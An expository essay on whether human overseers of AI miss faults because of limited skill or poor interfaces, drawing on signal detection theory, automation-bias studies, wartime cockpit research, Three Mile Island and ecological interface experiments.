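# Operator skill and interface design as limits on human oversight of AI

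## What could limit an overseer, and how can the limits be told apart?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system or review its output, and can correct, reject or stop it. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that a program has already marked up and a moderator ruling on posts that a classifier has flagged. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

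Overseers of AI systems sometimes miss faults, broadly because they lack skill or because the interface is poor. Skill includes knowledge of the subject, practice in it, and practice at catching the errors AI systems make. The interface is everything through which the overseer sees and acts, including displays, alerts, explanations, on-screen instructions, the queue of cases, and the controls. "Tools" is a broader term that covers the interface and any software that helps with checking, such as a search engine, a second AI that criticises the first, or a proof checker.

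Whether an organisation recruits and trains overseers or redesigns their interface depends on which it blames for poor oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, mention one remedy of each kind, training for overseers and confidence scores attached to the AI's outputs, and note that the benefits of such measures seem inconsistent. This is roughly what we would expect if the limit differs between jobs, because each remedy would help only in jobs where it addresses the actual limit. Small, noisy studies could also produce inconsistent results.

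### Notice, diagnose, intervene

An overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, diagnose what it is and how much it matters, and then intervene. Gaube and colleagues divide the same sequence into smaller steps. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether a workable action exists.

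In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people an everyday oversight task, checking an AI's marking of student tests. The participants, who had backgrounds in psychology or computer science, received 82 answers (41 for each of two exercises), a printed sample solution, and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had assigned. They had 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds an answer.

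Suppose a student writes a fluent answer that gets the central concept backwards, and the AI gives it full points. An overseer who half remembers the lecture reads the answer, finds the expected terms and moves on because she lacks the skill to spot the error. An overseer who knows the material thoroughly can miss the same answer because of the interface, which makes all 82 marks look alike on paper and doesn't point her to the doubtful ones.

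If she does notice, she has to work out whether the model made a single mistake or gives credit for the right vocabulary wherever it appears, in which case other marks in the pile are wrong too. She can tell very little from the number of points alone, and the workshop participants asked for insight into the AI's abilities and how it reached its decisions. But a printed rationale would help only someone who has seen enough AI marking to recognise the pattern.

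Both the interface and the overseer's skill can also limit intervention. Changing one mark is easy, but correcting a pattern requires a control for it, such as a way to send all 41 answers back with a revised instruction. A stack of paper has no such control. Even with one, an overseer with too little practice might write an instruction that takes points away from good answers with unusual wording.

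Most participants resorted to checking every test in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak spots or concentrating on borderline cases. These are the impressions of a dozen people in a workshop, so they don't show how many wrong marks a better sheet would have caught.

Some failures come from neither skill nor interface. The organiser, for example, set the limit of fifteen seconds per answer. Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A tired or indifferent expert lacks self-control or fitting intentions, even with an excellent screen. Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of whatever the AI produces. Researchers who compare skill with interface have to hold time,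 authority and incentives constant, or they will mistake the effects of these factors for effects of skill or interface.

### Pilot error or cockpit error

The dispute is older than AI. Paul Fitts, who headed the psychology branch of the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, wrote in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (1949) that engineers had traditionally designed machines and psychologists had worked out how to select and train the people who would run them. He complained that his profession had mostly taken the engineers' work as given and helped people adapt to it.

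The B-17 bomber had already shown the problem with that arrangement in the Second World War. The aircraft worked and the pilots were well trained, yet they kept crashing on landing. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the same laboratory, saw that the flap and landing gear levers sat side by side and looked nearly identical, so pilots under stress often pulled up the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. According to *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), the C-47's two controls were well apart and worked differently, and its pilots did not make this mistake. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared.

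In 1947 Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones extended this reasoning to the whole cockpit. They collected 460 accounts of errors with controls and, according to Walsh, found that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill. A companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments and signals. Fitts and Jones interviewed fifty pilots individually and fifty in groups, and received 524 printed forms, 187 of which described a usable error. They asked each pilot for a detailed account of a mistake he had made or seen someone else make, and collected all the accounts anonymously.

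The largest category, 18% of the errors, involved dials on which the pilot had to combine several pointers, or a pointer and a number in a little window. Thirty-six pilots, accounting for most of that category, described an altimeter misread by exactly 1,000 feet. In most cases the pilot believed he was higher than he was. The altimeter used three pointers on one small face to show about 2,000 distinguishable steps between the ground and 40,000 feet. Another 17% of the errors were reversals, in which a pilot read, for example, the direction of a bank backwards and made it steeper by trying to correct it. First pilots made 125 of the 270 errors and cadets made 48. Fitts and Jones concluded that such errors were not confined to any one level of experience, and that proper instrument design should eliminate most of them.

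That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Fitts and Jones said they began by assuming that many "pilot errors" are really design errors, and they then sorted the accounts by what was difficult about the instrument. They did not compare altimeters in this study; their colleague Walter Grether was doing that separately. Their counts also don't account for hours flown. If first pilots flew most of the hours, their 125 errors could mean that they erred much less often per hour than cadets did. The study therefore shows that experienced pilots still made errors, but not how much experience helps. A postwar newspaper article headlined *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* quotes Robert Garrett, an accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, who wanted both standard cockpits and more training.

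Their method has proved easier to reuse than their categories. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the 1947 questions to driving and computer use. The categories for control errors carried over fairly well, but those for reading instruments did less well, which suggests that the ways people misread a display depend a good deal on the display. Categories drawn up for dials would therefore need revising before they could be used for AI outputs.

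The old division of labour has a counterpart in the AI Act. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg on how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. The company that develops a high-risk system decides the oversight measures, including any interface built in for oversight. The organisation that deploys the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When an overseer misses something, the two therefore have opposite interests in whether the failure is attributed to the overseer's skill or to the interface.

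### Good judgement and readiness to object

The share of faults caught is a misleading score for an overseer, because a person who rejects everything catches every fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, deals with this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

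The theory needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases to which the overseer objects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases to which she objects. Behind both lies a simple picture. Every case leaves the overseer with some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty cases look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, since some sound cases look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The overseer objects when the impression passes a certain strength, and that cut-off is her criterion. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average faulty case and the average sound case as she perceives them, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

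d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, and z(0.9) is 1.28. Proportions below one half give the matching negative values, so z(0.2) is -0.84. The number c measures the criterion. It is positive for people who want a lot of evidence before they object and negative for people who object readily.

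Suppose two reviewers check AI-written reports. Reviewer A catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Reviewer B catches 90% and wrongly objects to 20%, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The two tell faulty reports from sound ones equally well, and Reviewer B catches more faults only because B objects more readily.

The practical implications depend on the base rate, the share of cases that are actually faulty. The lower half of the table shows a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 50 of which are faulty.

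| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Faulty reports missed | 10 | 5 |
| Sound reports rejected | 95 | 190 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 80.5% |

With half the reports faulty, both reviewers would be right 85% of the time. At a base rate of 5%, their accuracy differs by nine percentage points, even though neither reviewer judges reports any differently. Measuring plain accuracy therefore does not solve the problem with hit rates.

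Which reviewer is preferable depends on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people use and check AI, gives the rule for the best cut-off:

β* = [P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here β is a likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the evidence must be in a faulty case than in a sound one before the overseer objects. At a base rate of 5% the first bracket is 19, so an overseer who minds both kinds of mistake equally should object only when the evidence of a fault is very strong. Reviewer A's cut-off is a β of about 1.6 and Reviewer B's is about 0.63. Dividing 19 by each value shows that Reviewer A's cut-off is ideal when the stakes in a faulty report are about 12 times those in a sound one, and Reviewer B's when they are about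 30 times as high.

People have confused sensitivity with criterion and chosen the wrong remedy as a result. Factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion, so a remedy for declining sensitivity would fail. They also report that radiologists in the 1940s were troubled to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

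d′ is independent of the criterion only if the overseer's impressions of sound and faulty cases both follow bell curves with equal spread, and the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful. To test it, overseers have to rate how sure they are, because accept-or-reject decisions alone are not enough. In a small test, d′ can also come out infinite, because an overseer who catches all of four planted faults has a hit rate of 100%, and z of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, which here gives 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%.

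### When deference is a bias

Overseers of AI often have advice from a machine, either the AI under review or a second program that checks it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine does not flag.

Not all deference is bias. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) works out that an ideal overseer uses two criteria, an easier one after the machine has raised an alert and a harder one after it has stayed silent. Some invented figures show how large the gap should be. Let a checking program flag 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, with a base rate of 5%. After a flag, the chance of a fault is about 32%. Without one it is about 0.6%, or one in 170. An overseer who demanded the same evidence in both situations would be throwing information away. (If the same cases tend to fool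 both the program and the overseer, silence is worth less than this.)

Deference becomes bias when the overseer's criterion moves further than the machine's reliability warrants. Showing this requires knowing which cases were faulty. Experimenters choose cases whose answers they know, but outside the laboratory the right answer can be disputed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system whose developer supplies its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to adopt that standard, and without an agreed right answer nobody can tell whether relying on the machine led her to a wrong decision. The paper concludes that for now only expert testimony can prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

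Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran such an experiment with 290 members of the British public. Participants saw sets of sixteen words and judged whether a given theme was present, with feedback on the first ten puzzles and none on the last ten. Some had no help. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time, either alone or with additions such as an explanation. One group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did, so counting only right and wrong answers would have missed the interface's effect. Compared with the unaided group, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. It stayed close to the unaided level in the group that explored without a recommendation.

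Task knowledge showed the opposite pattern, predicting d′ but having no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as open to the criterion shift as novices. That is a stretch, because their participants were lay people who varied in their skill at word puzzles. Their scoring also counted a correctly spotted theme as a "hit", so the lower criterion means that people said a theme was present on less evidence. This is related to accepting an AI's error but doesn't measure it.

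The interface can also affect d′, and training can affect the criterion. A three-pointer altimeter reduces sensitivity because its dial makes 2,000 feet look like 3,000. Training can move the criterion, for instance by teaching overseers that faults are rarer or more serious than they thought. So d′ and c describe how an overseer is failing but do not identify the cause.

### Crossing people with displays

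To find out whether skill or the display is the limit, an experimenter has to vary both. In a crossed experiment, novices and experts each work with a poor display and with a good one, which makes four groups. Fitts wrote in 1949 that such designs, which study several variables and their interactions together, had proved especially productive. Researchers later used them in simulated control rooms.

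The next two tables show invented percentages of faults caught, assuming false alarms are equally common in all four groups. In the first table, the display is the limiting factor.

| Invented detection rates (%) | Poor display | Good display | Gain from display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Expert | 42 | 74 | 32 |
| Gain from skill | 2 | 4 | |

A main effect is the average gain from changing one thing. The good display adds 31 points on average (72 against 41), and expertise adds 3 (58 against 55). The interaction is the difference between experts' and novices' gains from the display. Experts gain 32 points and novices 30, so the interaction is 2, close to zero. The money should therefore go into the display, whether the operators are experts or novices. If the row and column labels were swapped, the same numbers would describe a job in which skill is the limit.

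In the second table, neither improvement does much without the other.

| Invented detection rates (%) | Poor display | Good display | Gain from display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Expert | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| Gain from skill | 5 | 35 | |

Both main effects are now 20 points, but each is an average of two very different gains. Skill and the better display each add 5 points alone and 35 when the other is already in place. The most important result is therefore the interaction, the 30-point difference between those gains. An organisation that only trained its people, or only bought the better display, would gain 5 points and might well conclude that the measure does not work.

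The interaction can also be negative. If novices' rates were 40 on the poor display and 75 on the good one, and experts' rates were 75 and 78, skill and display would be substitutes, because either one alone would give most of the improvement. Researchers hope for this kind of substitution when they use sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts with helpful tools can judge an AI's work as well as experts do.

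Fitts's rule of thumb was to reduce the larger source of error first. Independent errors add as squares, so if the machine contributes a typical error of 10 and the human one of 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. Eliminating the machine's error lowers the total to 50, a gain of 2%. The rule is sound as long as each source contributes to the error separately. It doesn't apply where a poor display cancels most of the benefit of expertise, as in the second table, because the two contributions can't be separated.

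In real experiments of this kind, false alarm rates will not stay equal on their own, so detection rates alone can be misleading. Suppose novices go from catching 40% of faults to catching 70% with the new display, while their false alarm rate rises from 5% to 19%. Their d′ is about 1.4 in both cases, so the display has made them more willing to object but no better at telling faults from normal behavior.

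Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. With four groups of equal size, the interaction as calculated above has twice the standard error of a main effect, so a study large enough to show that displays matter can easily be too small to show which operators they matter for.

Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, and experts differ from novices in ways other than skill. One is age, which Benk and Miller found also predicted sensitivity. Experts may also have used the old display for years, which puts a new one at a disadvantage until they have learned it. Training a random half of a group of novices avoids the first problem, but it tests skill gained in a few hours rather than over a career.

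Even so, a flawed crossed experiment is more informative than everyday records, which usually only let us compare one group of people on one interface with a different group on another. Suppose a hospital with novices and old screens catches 40% of an AI's errors, and a hospital with experts and new screens catches 80%. These results cover only two of the four combinations of skill and screen. The screens account for nearly all of the difference if novices would have caught 78% on the new screens, but skill does if experts would have caught 78% on the old ones. Or both missing figures might be 45%, as in the second table. A larger sample from the same two hospitals would not help, because it would still not include the other two combinations.

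The comparison between the B-17 and the C-47 is of this kind, since both the pilots and the cockpits differed. The result of Chapanis's change to the B-17 is stronger evidence because he changed only the knobs, though Walsh gives no accident figures from before and after. The seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggests evaluating oversight by comparing designs, such as different support interfaces. With one pool of overseers, that fills in only one row of the table. It can show which interface works best for those people, but not whether better-trained people would have needed it.

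### The information ceiling

Even an expert overseer cannot tell a faulty case from a sound one if the two look exactly the same through the tools. Gaube and colleagues' first precondition for monitoring is that information is available.

The size of the limit is easy to work out. Let q be the share of faulty cases that leave some visible trace. The remaining faulty cases look just like sound ones, so the overseer objects to them as often as she objects to sound ones, which is the false-alarm rate F. Even if she catches every fault that leaves a trace, then

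hit rate ≤ q + (1 − q) × F

If faults leave traces in 60% of faulty cases and the overseer's false-alarm rate is 10%, the best possible hit rate is 64%. Even a leading expert cannot exceed that rate without raising more false alarms. In the marking example, if the scanner has dropped the second page of a student's answer, the professor who wrote the exam is no more able than a first-year student to see that the AI never graded it.

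Twenty-five of the 270 accounts in the U.S. Air Force report come close to this. In each, a pilot trusted an instrument that had stopped working or was working badly, and nothing on the dial showed the fault. Fitts and Jones asked for a way to show that an instrument has failed. Pilots could still detect some such faults by comparing instruments, because a failed gyrocompass's reading will eventually differ from that of the magnetic compass next to it. Another five accounts concern pilots who forgot to make cross-checks of this kind. The ceiling depends on everything the overseer can reach, and part of an expert's skill is knowing where else to look. An overseer who can open the original file, rerun the code or telephone the student has a higher ceiling than one who has only the main screen.

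Lack of skill is not as hard a limit. A novice who cannot interpret a raw cue may manage if the display interprets it for her, for example by showing the altitude as a plain number instead of with three pointers. How much a display can make up for missing skill is an empirical question.

In a crossed experiment, a low ceiling makes experts and novices do about equally badly on the poor display, as with the 42 and 40 in the first table. The same pattern can also appear when the experts have never used that display, or when the time limit is too tight for anyone to use what they know. Experimenters can check this by giving the experts practice and ample time on the poor display, then adding the suspected missing cue and changing nothing else. If the experts' detection rate stays flat through the practice and rises sharply when the cue is added, with no matching rise in false alarms, the missing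 cue was the limit.

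## What do control-room experiments show?

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's light on the control panel depended on the electrical command to the valve, not on the valve's position. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted.

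President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It found that the operators' training had given them too little understanding of how a reactor behaves and had not prepared them for several failures at once. It also found that more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, that the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones, and that they could not see some important gauges.

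The accident can't show which problem mattered more, because it involved one crew and one panel. Better-trained operators might have realised that falling pressure together with a high water level meant a leak. That inference might have been unnecessary if the light had shown the valve's real position. The industry worked on both training and control rooms. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, the most fundamental change in training was a "systems approach", which the industry adapted from a US military method for designing instruction.

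### Displays for faults nobody foresaw

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three ways of controlling a complex system. In skill-based behaviour, an operator responds to what she sees without conscious thought, as a driver does when keeping to a lane. In rule-based behaviour, she recognises a familiar situation and applies a procedure she already knows, such as closing a particular valve when a particular alarm sounds. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so she uses her understanding of the plant to work out what is happening and which action would serve her goals.

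Knowledge-based behaviour is slow and demanding, and operators need it most when a fault is unforeseen. Ecological interface design is meant to make it easier. In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed that an interface should support all three kinds of behaviour without making people think harder than the task requires. Designers can't list every possible fault, but they know the constraints that govern the system, such as the conservation of mass and energy, so an ecological interface displays those constraints. For example, water entering a tank must either stay there or leave.

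Much of the research uses DURESS, short for Dual Reservoir System Simulation. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can feed either of two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting demand for water from each.

The conventional display is a diagram of the equipment that shows the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, the water levels and temperatures, and the demand. To tell whether a water level is behaving normally, the viewer must calculate how much water should be coming in. Suppose the main valve of the first stream is set to 8 and its two branch valves to 6 and 4. The branches could carry 10 between them, but the main valve limits the stream to 8. Reservoir 1, which is fed by the branch set to 6, gets six tenths of that, or 4.8. If the second stream's main valve is set to 10 and both its branches to 3,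 it carries 6 and sends 3 to reservoir 1. The total inflow to reservoir 1 should then be 7.8. If demand is also 7.8 and the level is falling, something is wrong.

The ecological display contains the same diagram and adds the flows and the balances of mass and energy. For each reservoir, a bar along the top shows the inflow and a bar along the bottom shows the outflow, with a line joining their ends. The water level should hold steady when the line is vertical and rise or fall when it slopes. If the level is falling while the line is vertical, the viewer can see without doing any arithmetic that water is being lost.

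### Engineering students against other students

In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) ran a crossed experiment on these two displays. Twelve participants were graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering, who had taken about five courses each in physics and in thermodynamics or related subjects. The other twelve were graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering. On a 20-question test about the physics of DURESS, the engineering students averaged 14.7 and the others 9.6.

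Every participant used both displays, and half started with each one. On every trial, the participant watched the simulation for 25 to 30 seconds without touching it. The screen then went blank, and the participant estimated the final values of 34 variables and answered questions about what had happened. Half of the events obeyed the laws of physics. These included a steady state, an ordinary change in water level, a leak, a blocked valve, and a change in the temperature of the incoming water. In the other half, the variables moved in ways that made no physical sense together. Because some events were normal, a participant who called everything a fault would have scored badly.

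Vicente scored the diagnoses at three levels of detail: whether the participant could tell physically possible events from impossible ones, could also tell faults from normal operation, and could identify the exact type of event. In the main analysis, the ecological display produced better diagnosis at all three levels (p < 0.001 for each). The engineers' scores looked somewhat better than the others', particularly at the finer levels, but neither this difference nor the interaction between expertise and display was statistically significant.

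A second analysis counted, within each group, how many people did better with each display.

| Level of diagnosis | Group | Better with ecological | Better with conventional | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Engineers | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| | Others | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Impossible, normal or fault | Engineers | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| | Others | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Exact type of event | Engineers | 11 | 0 | 1 |
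| | Others | 7 | 4 | 1 |

No engineer did worse with the ecological display at the two finer levels, while four or five of the others did. A sign test, which considers only the direction of each person's change, showed a significant benefit for the engineers at those levels but no significant benefit for the others. An exact test comparing the two groups gave p-values of 0.021 and 0.047. These results suggest that people need some knowledge of physics to benefit fully from a display that shows it.

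Vicente gave more weight to these counts than to the main analysis, arguing that the untrained students' scores varied so widely that they hid a real difference. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. There were three tests between groups, all one-tailed, so they could detect only a larger benefit among the engineers. A tiny improvement also counted the same as a huge one. But with only twelve people in each group, the main analysis could easily have missed a real interaction. The scores came only from the second session with each display, so they covered ten events per person per display, just three of them faults.

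The experiment tested only one component of skill, knowledge of the subject. It left out practice at the task and at catching faults, so it doesn't show that skill hardly matters in control rooms. The engineers were experts in theory who had never operated the system. Vicente chose them because experienced operators can often diagnose a rehearsed incident from a familiar pattern, so their success is weak evidence that a display helps them understand the plant. Participants also received no feedback, so that the novices would remain novices.

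Knowledge did help the engineers reconstruct the values more accurately from memory. Their advantage was largest for normal events, smaller for faults and smallest for impossible events. Vicente argues that experts use the constraints they know to organise what they see, so they gain most when most of those constraints hold. A single fault breaks only one or two constraints, which may be why expertise can still help with a fault the expert has never seen before.

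The large effect of the display is also hard to interpret, because the ecological display contained more information as well as arranging it differently. When a valve was blocked, the conventional display still showed it as open and gave no flow reading, so viewers could only infer the blockage from its effects on the reservoirs. The ecological display had a flow bar that dropped to zero. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra information. Vicente replied to a version of this objection that extra information helps only if it is relevant, and that nobody would diagnose a fault better by seeing the temperatures of the world's major cities. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having a flow reading and how much from drawing it well.

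### Months of practice

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1997) reports a six-month study in which people operated DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation. This gave them time to get to know a display well, which a few half-minute clips can't do. One group used an ecological interface and the other a conventional equipment diagram. They started the system up, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. Overall, the ecological interface helped people detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and compensate for them more quickly.

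Performance also differed substantially between individuals. This is a serious problem when two groups use different interfaces, because one group may contain more able people. At the end of the study, each group switched to the other's interface, which made it possible to compare people with themselves. If someone who had been quick to find faults slows down on the conventional diagram, her ability can't be the whole explanation. But after six months the comparison isn't clean, because people bring what they learned on one interface to the next. In Vicente's earlier experiment, even a short period with the dense ecological display improved people's later memory for equipment settings on the simpler one.

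Some students in the six-month project learned surprisingly little about the system. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, explain that the students had no initial training and had to discover how things worked, and that some didn't actively reflect on what the ecological display showed. This is worrying because, even with a good display, a person can learn to keep a line vertical without learning why, and may then be helpless when the line is missing.

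Maddox criticized the project in the journal *Human Factors* in 1996, and the three researchers replied in the same volume. The researchers acknowledged that faults are difficult to test in an interactive simulation because the same fault can be hard for one person and easy for another, depending on how each has set up the system. If a pump fails, someone who isn't using it may not experience a fault at all.

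In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente avoided this difficulty by changing how the whole plant behaved. They also pointed out a gap in the earlier argument. People may do better on unfamiliar faults with an ecological interface just because it is better in general. To show that it helps people cope with novelty, researchers have to show that novelty harms performance less with this interface than with others.

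Sixteen engineering students each operated DURESS II for about 25 hours, eight with the ecological interface and eight with the conventional one. They had to bring both reservoirs to the required temperatures and outflows and hold them there for five minutes. After 60 trials, the researchers started varying how quickly the pumps, valves and heaters responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower. Completion times rose by 24% with the ecological interface and by 43% with the conventional one. The ecological group had also been faster before the change.

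Two of the eight students with the conventional interface still coped well. They had discovered that they could set the first heater to match the demand on the first reservoir, and the second heater to a third of the demand on the second. These rules work because, at a steady temperature, a heater has to supply heat in proportion to the outflow multiplied by the temperature rise. The ratio of one third fits incoming water at 10°C, which must gain 30 degrees to reach 40°C in the first reservoir but only 10 to reach 20°C in the second. The two students had worked out for themselves part of what the ecological display showed.

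So skill can substitute for a better display to some extent, but most of the group did not find the rules, even though all of them had studied fluid mechanics or thermodynamics. Skill was also enough only because the target temperatures stayed fixed, which kept the arithmetic simple. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente note that this strategy works only when the reasoning is within people's mental capacity.

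Their second experiment tested whether the arrangement of the information matters. Sixteen other students practised with the ecological interface for 60 trials. For half of them, the researchers then began changing the scales of individual components from trial to trial. For the rest, they changed the scales of the mass and energy balances, so that a vertical line no longer meant that inflow equalled outflow. Completion times rose by 14% in the group with unreliable component scales and by 33% in the group with unreliable balances. The plant behaved as before, so the slowdown is good evidence that people relied on the shapes and not merely on having more numbers. Here too, two of the eight students with unreliable balances compensated by calculation.

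In *Making the most of ecological interface design*, Torenvliet and colleagues (2000) investigated whether operators need particular cognitive characteristics to benefit fully from advanced control rooms. Borst and colleagues summarise the evidence as suggesting that "holists", who prefer to grasp a whole before its parts, learn from ecological interfaces more easily than "serialists", who work step by step. If so, comparing average performance on two displays can hide that some people gain a lot and others nothing.

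### Taking the display away

An ecological interface might also build skills that people need but lack. This would be valuable because automation can erode the expertise people need when it fails, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Borst and colleagues tested whether such an interface could build skill in sixteen aerospace students who were new to air traffic control.

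The students learned to spot aircraft on course to pass too close to each other and to turn one away. All studied the same five rules of thumb, such as that the slower aircraft should usually pass behind the faster one. Half also trained with an ecological display that showed every combination of speed and heading that would lead a selected aircraft into a conflict. Each nearby aircraft appeared as a triangular forbidden zone, and the controller had to move the selected aircraft's arrow out of these zones. The display could therefore show why a rule worked. For example, turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one often required only a small change of heading and left plenty of free space.

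On the second day, after a short recap, the researchers removed the display. The students practised for another 55 minutes on an ordinary radar screen and then handled five test scenes. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, leaving seven students in each. The two groups did not differ significantly in recognising the type of conflict, choosing which aircraft to turn, or choosing which way to turn it. The ecological group tended to take longer over these decisions, but not significantly so. Every student kept the aircraft safely apart.

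In four of the five conflict types, however, students who had trained with the ecological display sent aircraft on shorter detours. The students thought aloud, and the researchers classified their first approach to each scene. The ecological group weighed possible solutions against wider goals in 11 of 35 cases, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. In one of the scenes where a third aircraft made the usual rule of thumb fail, three of the seven students without ecological training chose the wrong solution, compared with one of the seven who had it.

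These results are more encouraging than the lack of a difference on the main task suggests, but they are tentative. Seven people per group is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit or to put much weight on a difference of three errors to one. One of the four detour results was only just significant (p = 0.048). Classifying spoken thoughts requires judgement, and no separate analyst checked the classifications. The other group may also have caught up during the 55 minutes of ordinary practice. The most these results suggest is that about an hour and a half with a good display changed how people thought about the task, without measurably improving their performance on its central part. An organisation that wants its overseers to manage without their usual tools would need to train them for that directly.

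### Licensed operators in a full-scale simulator

Real control-room operators have years of practice, and a real plant has far more than two reservoirs. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six licensed crews in a detailed simulator of the type of 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor they operated at work. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers scored only the turbine operator.

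The crews used three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced set kept the traditional diagrams and added small trend graphs and other graphics. The ecological set showed the constraints underlying the turbine side of the plant, but operators still had to use traditional displays for the rest. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three of them covered by plant procedures. The first five to ten minutes of each scenario, before any alarm, tested operators' ability to detect the problem, and the next 30 to 40 minutes tested how well they dealt with it.

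What counts as good performance is not obvious in a plant this complex, so the researchers used the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS). Before the experiment, experts in running the plant worked out the best response to each scenario and divided it into items worth up to three points. An item might give three points for noticing a slow pressure drop at once and one point for noticing it late. During the scenario, an expert watched and listened to the operators and awarded the points. The score is the average over all items. Like a licensing examination, it measures how close an operator came to the experts' solution, but it has no pass mark and is meaningful only for comparisons.

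The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in detecting problems that procedures did not cover. In other situations, the differences between the three sets of displays were negligible. This interaction of display, scenario type and phase accounted for 12% of the variance in scores (p = 0.02). The display had no significant effect on average.

That is roughly where the theory predicts a benefit, although Lau and colleagues had also expected one in the later phase of the unfamiliar scenarios. They suggest it did not appear there because operators who have understood a problem mostly carry out familiar actions, and because all three sets had the same controls. The lack of a benefit in familiar scenarios also makes sense, since operators who already have a procedure specifying what to look for have less need of a display that helps them reason about the unexpected.

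Each of the six crews faced one unfamiliar scenario with each set of displays, so the main result depends on only six short periods of monitoring with the ecological set. The expert who scored the operators could presumably see which displays they were using. However, some features of the study worked against the ecological displays. The operators had about seven hours of training in the experiment but years of experience with their plant's traditional layout. The researchers also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found the work. Both newer sets appeared to reduce that difficulty, so the adjustment may have removed some of their benefit.

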